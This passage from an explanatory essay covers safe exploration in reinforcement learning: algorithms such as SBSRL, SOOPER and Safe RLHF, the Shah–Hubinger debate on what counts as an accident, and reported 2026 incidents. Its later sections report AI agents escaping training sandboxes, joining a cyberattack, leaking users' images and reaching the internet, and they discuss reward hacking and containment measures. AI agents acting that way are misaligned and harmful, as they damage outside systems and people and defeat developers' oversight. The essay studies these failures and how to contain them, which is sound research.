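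where $J_r$ and $J_c$ are expected total reward and cost, $\mu_n$ is the average model, $f_n^m$ is guess number $m$, and $\Delta_\zeta$ is the safety margin. $J_{s_n}$ is the total uncertainty that the policy would meet, and $d_\sigma^n$ is the minimum required.

With enough guesses, at least one is probably within a small distance $\zeta$ of the truth. A policy that is safe under all the guesses is safe under that one, and the margin covers the difference between that guess and the truth. Vignola and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode, including the first. The proof requires smooth dynamics, random disturbances with a bell-shaped distribution, and at least one policy that is safe under every model the initial knowledge allows. It does not guarantee that the actual cost of each episode stays within the limit.

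"Enough guesses" can be a very large number. The sufficient number in their proof is

$$M \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log\left(1 - e^{-d_x\left(B^2/2 + \phi(\zeta)\right)}\right)}$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted probability that no guess is close enough, $d_x$ is the number of state variables, $B$ bounds the error of the initial model, and $\phi(\zeta)$ is a non-negative term that grows as $\zeta$ shrinks. Take seven state variables, a $B$ of 2 and a $\delta$ of 5%. Even if $\phi$ were zero, the formula would call for about 3.6 million guesses. The experiments used 30 with Gaussian processes and five with neural networks, so their results say more about how the method behaves in practice than about the theorem.

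On two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart, SBSRL stayed within the cost limit throughout training and came close to the best possible reward. A version that checked cost only under the average model exceeded the limit on both tasks.

The researchers also trained a remote-controlled race car to reach a goal without hitting tyres. Gaussian processes are too slow for this task, so they used the five neural networks, which have no safety proof. They first trained the networks on 25,000 recorded steps from a safe but mediocre policy, then let the car learn for 75 episodes. They set a limit on the energy lost in collisions that allowed light contact. Over three runs, the car improved on the earlier policy and stayed within the limit.

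### Falling back on a policy that already works

The mediocre driving policy can do more than supply data. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, keep such a policy ready throughout training, which makes their algorithm, SOOPER, a modern form of the trusted policy oversight on the 2016 list. Before each action, SOOPER computes

$$\Phi = \underbrace{\sum_{\tau<t} \gamma^\tau c_\tau}_{\text{cost so far}} + \gamma^t \, Q_c(s_t, a_t)$$

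$Q_c$ is a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the agent takes the proposed action and then follows the fallback policy. If $\Phi$ is below the limit, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, the fallback policy takes over. For example, if there is no discounting, the limit is 15 and the agent has incurred a cost of 6, it may take an action with an estimated future cost of 8, but not 10.

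The agent does its riskier learning inside its own model of the environment. An episode in the model ends whenever the fallback policy would have taken over, and the agent receives a cautious estimate of what the fallback would have earned from that point. The agent therefore learns to stay in control only where it can do better than the fallback. A bonus for visiting uncertain states leads it to collect data that make its estimates less pessimistic, so the fallback takes over less often.

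Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. They also prove that the average shortfall from the best safe policy goes to zero as training continues. As with SBSRL, the proofs assume smooth dynamics and reliable error margins. They also make the demanding assumption that, from every state, the fallback policy's expected future cost is no higher than that of the best safe policy. A driving policy that is safe on its usual route may not meet this requirement if it takes over at high speed, a metre from a tyre.

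In simulation, the researchers trained fallback policies under altered dynamics, to mimic an inaccurate simulator, and then let SOOPER learn under the true dynamics. It stayed within the limits on all five tasks. On a real race car, with a fallback policy from a simulator, SOOPER roughly doubled the policy's reward during training and met the cost limit throughout all five runs.

Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026), in *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, go further and aim for no visits to unsafe states at all. Their agent gathers data only with a policy $\pi_b$ that they assume to be safe, either hand-designed or learned from safe recordings. The improved policy gives each action a probability proportional to

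$$\pi_b(a \mid s)\, e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}$$

where $Q$ is the action's estimated value and $\lambda$ sets how closely the agent sticks to $\pi_b$. An action that the safe policy hardly ever takes therefore stays rare unless its estimated value is very high. The method improved on the safe policy in FrozenLake, a 16-cell grid world, and in several versions of the pole-balancing task CartPole. It did poorly in CartPole with continuous actions when $\pi_b$ was an imperfect copy learned from data. Lim and colleagues ran no hardware tests, and safety during training rests entirely on the assumption about $\pi_b$.

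### Asking for help when unsure

SBSRL and SOOPER both need a safe initial policy, a cost signal, and an environment that is reset after each episode. According to *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), earlier theoretical work on agents without outside help relied on the same three assumptions. The paper instead studies an agent that can ask a mentor what to do.

An agent that can ask a mentor for help needs to know when to ask. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) assumes that the agent can measure how similar two states are, and that what it learns in one state applies to similar ones, less reliably the more the states differ. The agent follows a standard learning algorithm in familiar states and asks the mentor, who shows it the right action, in unfamiliar ones.

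They prove that the agent's total shortfall from the mentor's reward and its number of questions both grow more slowly than the number of steps. If the number of questions grew with the square root of the number of steps, for example, the agent would ask 100 questions in its first 10,000 steps and 1,000 in its first million. The result holds without resets and in environments with traps.

A vanishing average is not enough for catastrophes. An agent with one catastrophe in its first 100 steps, ten in its first 10,000 and 100 in its first million has a rate that falls towards zero, and it has still caused 100 catastrophes. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* therefore proves something stronger, that the total chance of a catastrophe over the whole run goes to zero as the run gets longer. (A longer run also allows more questions.)

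Plaut acknowledges that a perfect measure of similarity is unrealistic, and experiments in the video game CoinRun suggest that a good substitute is hard to find. The agents trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents ran past it to the right-hand wall. Plaut and collaborators then let agents call for help and compared ways of deciding when to ask. Several established methods for detecting unfamiliar situations, including one based on an ensemble, did no better than asking at random. The neural-network versions of SBSRL and SOOPER also measure uncertainty by disagreement within an ensemble. Their ensembles predict physical motion, which may well be easier than noticing that a coin has moved, but the CoinRun result is a reason to be cautious about their uncertainty estimates.

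### The price of caution

Cohen and colleagues give a small example of a sensible agent that stops exploring. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other has a 50% chance of never giving any reward; otherwise, it gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action early is worthwhile. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever give a reward drops to 1 in 103. Trying it again is then worth at most about 0.455, compared with 0.5 for the first action, so the agent never does. If the second action later starts giving rewards, the agent misses half of the reward it could have had from then on.

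As a child, one of the three researchers wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing out.

Safe exploration algorithms can miss better policies in a similar way. SBSRL's near-optimality proof covers only safe policies that the agent can reach from its initial ones through gradual changes, with every intermediate policy also safe. For example, a car that can neither brake nor turn back may start with a safe policy that passes a tyre on the left, while the faster line passes on the right. Any gradual change in steering from one to the other includes a policy that hits the tyre, so SBSRL is not guaranteed to find the faster line, however much data it collects on the left.

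## Does the problem matter for pretrained models?

A pretrained model gets its prior knowledge from text, whereas the agents in the previous section get theirs from a mentor, a rough model of the environment or a fallback policy. Developers first train a neural network to predict large amounts of human writing, then use RL to improve its answers or teach it to carry out tasks. Before its first RL episode, the model can already explain why someone shouldn't put a wet mop in a socket or buy a tiger to learn about tigers.

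### Why pretraining could make exploration safer

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that an agent doesn't need to explore if it can get the same information another way, such as from human input. Shah wasn't discussing pretrained models, but the point seems to apply to them, because pretraining supplies a vast amount of such information. That information mostly covers dangers people have written about, though. A model may know that deleting a company's only copy of its records is a disaster and still be unable to tell that the folder it is about to delete holds the only copy.

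Much RL on language models also takes place where mistakes can't cause damage. When a model writes a solution to a maths problem and a program checks the answer, a wrong solution wastes only electricity. Ray and colleagues accepted in 2019 that dangerous exploration is usually not a concern when all training happens in a simulator, and the same reasoning applies to text that nobody acts on. But exploration can still be dangerous when people rely on the text. The paper's examples of the problem include a question-answering system that misleads people about medical emergencies and a recommender system that shows users psychologically harmful content.

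Developers can also penalise a model for drifting away from its pretrained behaviour. The objective is then

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi[R] - \beta \, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where $R$ is the reward, $\pi_0$ is the model before RL, $D_{KL}$ measures how far the two policies differ, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy gives each action a probability proportional to $\pi_0 \, e^{R/\beta}$, the same form that Lim and colleagues use to keep their agent close to a safe policy.

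Suppose the pretrained model takes some destructive action one time in a million. If the action earns no extra reward, the rate stays at one in a million. If it earns one point more than the alternatives and $\beta$ is 0.1, its odds rise by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and the model takes it about 2% of the time. The penalty is therefore much less effective against harmful actions that earn extra reward than against those that don't.

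### Whose accident is it?

Shah made the remark about human input in an exchange with Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, soon after the release of Safety Gym. They disagreed about what safe exploration research tries to prevent. Shah reported the usual definition in machine learning, which is that the agent makes no mistakes, even by accident. Hubinger replied that the meaning of "accident" depends on the point of view:

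- For an engineer outside the system, any unintended failure is an accident. That takes in most of AI safety.
- Judged by the training objective, an accident is anything that earns a very low reward. That takes in every failure to generalise from training to new situations.
- For the model itself, an accident is a failure that it didn't intend. Hubinger found this the most sensible meaning, although it applies only to a model with goals of its own.

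Hubinger argued that, under the last meaning, avoiding accidents is a capabilities problem and hardly a safety problem, because a model that makes fewer mistakes by its own standards is better at achieving its goals, even harmful ones.

Hubinger preferred to define the field using a distinction Shah had drawn earlier. Within-episode exploration means gathering information that helps the agent in the current episode, as when the cleaning robot opens a cupboard to look for the mop. Shah's example was OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota. Its designers randomly varied the game's conditions during training, and it learned to go and check how much health a particular monster had in each game.

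Across-episode exploration gathers information for later episodes, often by doing worse in the current one. The robot might try an unfamiliar detergent tonight, and probably clean worse, to give the training algorithm data on how well the detergent works. An agent that maximises tonight's reward has no reason to do this, so designers have to add such exploration through random actions or a bonus. Hubinger thought safe exploration research was meant to make this added exploration less damaging, especially where an agent learns in the real world and might crash a real car to gather data about crashes.

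Shah agreed that the engineer's definition doesn't suit very powerful AI systems but defended it for current ones. Someone who wants to train a self-driving car without any collisions knows what counts as an accident and can use that knowledge to guide training. Shah added that the published methods, including human blocking in *Trial without Error* and the algorithms for Safety Gym, all improve exploration from the engineer's point of view, not the agent's.

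Alex Ray, who had helped build Safety Gym, largely accepted the distinction but doubted that it would last. People learn without any episode boundaries, and Ray expected, without much confidence, that the boundaries would become obsolete in RL too and the two kinds of exploration would merge. Ray also expected the line between accidents and other outcomes to blur. Engineers want to keep a robot arm from wearing out its joints as well as from hitting a table, though only hitting the table is an accident. Hubinger answered that even without episodes, one could still ask whether the training objective itself rewards the exploration.

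An agent that works for hours on a single task with a web browser and a command line does much of its exploring within the episode. It opens files, tries commands and looks for ways around obstacles, and training rewards all of this if the task gets done. Designers can't make such an agent safe by turning down a separate rule for random actions. Hubinger had already observed that in modern RL algorithms generally, a single learned policy both gathers information and uses it, so designers can't first show that the policy is safe without exploration and then treat exploration as a separate engineering problem.

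Exploration of this kind also serves whatever goal the agent has already learned. In Hubinger's example, a model has learned to look for a green arrow in a maze, although its designers wanted it to reach the end. In a larger maze, it will explore efficiently to find the arrow, but it won't try both the arrow and the end to see which one the designers meant. So better exploration can make such a model more capable without correcting its goal.

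### Safe RLHF and the limit on harmful answers

When OpenAI announced Safety Gym in 2019, it named three directions for further work, including learning rewards and costs from human preferences. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2024) did this for a language model. It builds on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and RL trains the language model to write answers that this network scores highly.

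Ordinary RLHF asks people for one overall preference, which is awkward when a detailed answer to a dangerous question is more helpful and a refusal is less harmful. Dai and colleagues separate the two judgements:

1. Annotators label each answer as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then rank two answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.
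2. A reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings. A cost model learns from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels, so that it gives harmful answers a positive cost and harmless ones a negative cost.
3. RL trains the language model to earn a high reward while a Lagrangian multiplier, the adjustable fine from the second section, holds down the cost.

They ran three rounds of this on Alpaca-7B, a fairly small language model that follows instructions. Human evaluators judged the resulting model more helpful and less harmful than the original, and the adjustable multiplier worked better than a fixed trade-off between reward and cost. In the training data, both answers were unsafe in 44% of the pairs that annotators judged in the first round, and in 6% by the third. Part of that fall may come from the prompts, because the third round had 942 safety-related prompts that the researchers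 classed as unsolved, compared with 3,491 in the first.

The method does not by itself make exploration safe. A language model explores by writing answers, and the cost model needs harmful examples to learn to recognize them. The first round alone included 13,687 pairs in which both answers were unsafe. These did little damage because they went to annotators rather than to people who might act on them. If an agent with an email account trained in the same way, the cost model would score a harmful email only after the agent had written it, and nothing in the algorithm would stop the agent from sending it.

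The limit on cost is weaker than it looks, even for text. Dai and colleagues first state the condition that they would like to impose, which is that every answer $y$ to every prompt $x$ should have a cost $C(y,x)$ of at most zero. Because RL methods can't easily guarantee this, they replace it with a condition on the average:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[C(y,x)\right] + d \le 0$$

The designers choose $d$, and a larger $d$ makes the condition stricter. Suppose $d$ is zero, nine answers have a cost of −2 each, and the tenth has a cost of 15. The average is −0.3, so the model satisfies the condition while giving one very harmful answer in ten. A larger $d$ would rule out this example, but enough low-cost answers could still offset an occasional very harmful one.

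An average limit can therefore be met even when the answers to particular prompts are unsafe, just as Safety Gym's limit can be met when one episode in forty is disastrous. Negative costs make the problem worse. In Safety Gym the lowest possible cost is zero, so an episode gets no extra credit for being especially safe. Here, an extremely harmless answer about houseplants can have a negative cost, which offsets the cost of a dangerous answer about poisons.

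### Did reinforcement learning move into the real world?

Ray and colleagues predicted in 2019 that RL would shift from training in simulators to training directly in the real world. They reasoned that nobody could build good enough simulators for very complex systems or for tasks that involve interacting with people. In its announcement that year, OpenAI named robotics and internet-based tasks as the areas where agents would need to be safe while learning.

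The prediction about the internet came true for a while. According to IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026), OpenAI considers live internet access useful for teaching models to browse and do other web-based tasks, but in October 2026 it announced that its most advanced models would train without it. The shift has been more cautious in robotics. The race cars in the previous section learned on real tracks, but they started from recorded driving or from a policy trained in a simulator.

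The forecast assumed that developers would choose to train agents in the real world. In the most serious incidents of 2026, agents reached it from environments that were supposed to be closed. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that in July thousands of OpenAI's agents left their sandbox, an isolated computing environment for running untested models, and hundreds took part in a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI later acknowledged dozens more incidents during testing, including some that affected government websites in the United States and Australia and others in which agents leaked private images from ChatGPT users.

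OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) announced that the company had paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned RL run remained on hold. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, when the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. On the day it was published, EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) linked to the outlet's report that California had sued OpenAI over at least 80 escapes from testing environments.

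These events weaken the argument that RL in a closed setting does no damage, because that argument holds only while the setting stays closed. The UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) makes the general point that risks now emerge earlier, during AI development.

### Ignorance or a badly specified reward?

It is less clear that these are cases of the problem that Amodei and colleagues described in 2016, in which an agent does harm out of ignorance. The timing of the 2026 incidents fits that description, since the models were still under development. But a model under development isn't always learning. Kahn reports that the agent in the September incident was being tested on an information-search task, so it may not have been learning at the time.

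The agent's apparent competence suggests a different explanation. Internet access is useful to an agent whose task is to find information, so getting it looks more like success than a blunder. On this reading, the fault lies in the objective, which rewarded finding the information and didn't penalize rule-breaking enough. That would make the incident related to reward hacking, which the 2016 paper treated as a separate problem from safe exploration.

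OpenAI's August plan gives this reading some support. It lists reward hacking, deception and unauthorised access together as misaligned behaviours that become more dangerous as models improve. Its remedies include reward models that better detect and discourage unsafe behaviour, and training that makes models less likely to exploit weaknesses in rewards and graders. But the plan doesn't trace any particular incident to a faulty reward, so it doesn't show what caused the escapes.

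More knowledge should make agents safer if they do harm out of ignorance, but more dangerous if they do harm by competently pursuing a bad objective. In the second case, knowledge adds to the danger because the text that teaches a model about danger also teaches it how computer networks work. The evidence so far favours the second explanation. OpenAI concluded from the July incident that isolated environments alone can't contain highly capable models, which is a concern about capability rather than ignorance. Comparisons between more and less capable models are confounded, though, because developers give their hardest tasks to their most capable models and probably watch them most closely.

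Exploration still matters on the second reading. Suppose an agent explores many approaches to a task and one of them happens to break out of the sandbox. If a faulty reward scores that attempt highly, training makes the behaviour more likely. To an engineer, or to a company whose website the agent attacks, the first escape is an accident in Shah's sense. But it may not have been a mistake by the agent's own standards, and in that case a more careful explorer would do it again.

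### A stored web as a simulator

OpenAI's remedy is close to the 2016 idea of letting agents explore in simulation. *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the models now use a stored version of the web. An agent can search it and follow its links without accessing live websites.

Training on a stored copy of the web doesn't automatically teach an agent to be careful in reality, which was the other purpose of simulation in the 2016 proposal. If an agent attacks a copy of a website and nothing bad follows, it may learn only that attacks carry no penalty. Training has to penalize the attempt, and OpenAI wrote in August that it was adding more training on behaviour that could harm external systems. A stored copy is also a poor substitute for the parts of the web that respond, such as a shop that processes an order or a stranger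 who replies to a message. Ray and colleagues expected simulators to handle interaction with people badly.

A model with strong hacking skills might break out of its simulated environment, which a simulated helicopter can't do. OpenAI therefore requires its containment to hold even against an agent that is trying to escape, and uses teams of its own models to test the barriers. According to EconoTimes, if a frontier research model reaches the internet anyway, the system alerts security staff and automatically pauses the work. Staff can also order a halt, which stops the model's output within 35 seconds. OpenAI doesn't claim that its isolated environments are impossible to breach. In August it estimated that monitoring a model's activity adds about 20% to the computing cost of that activity.

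OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier RL run. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument about risk used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI treats that as a distant aim because new abilities emerge at each level of capability and make rigorous arguments difficult.

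The ban on live internet access applies only to the research stage and will last until OpenAI judges that its safeguards have improved enough. Once a model has passed tests of its behaviour and of the monitors' ability to detect unsafe actions, employees can use it with access to the internet and company systems. Amodei and colleagues expected that some real-world exploration would probably always be necessary, and for these models it now begins when the company's own employees use them.
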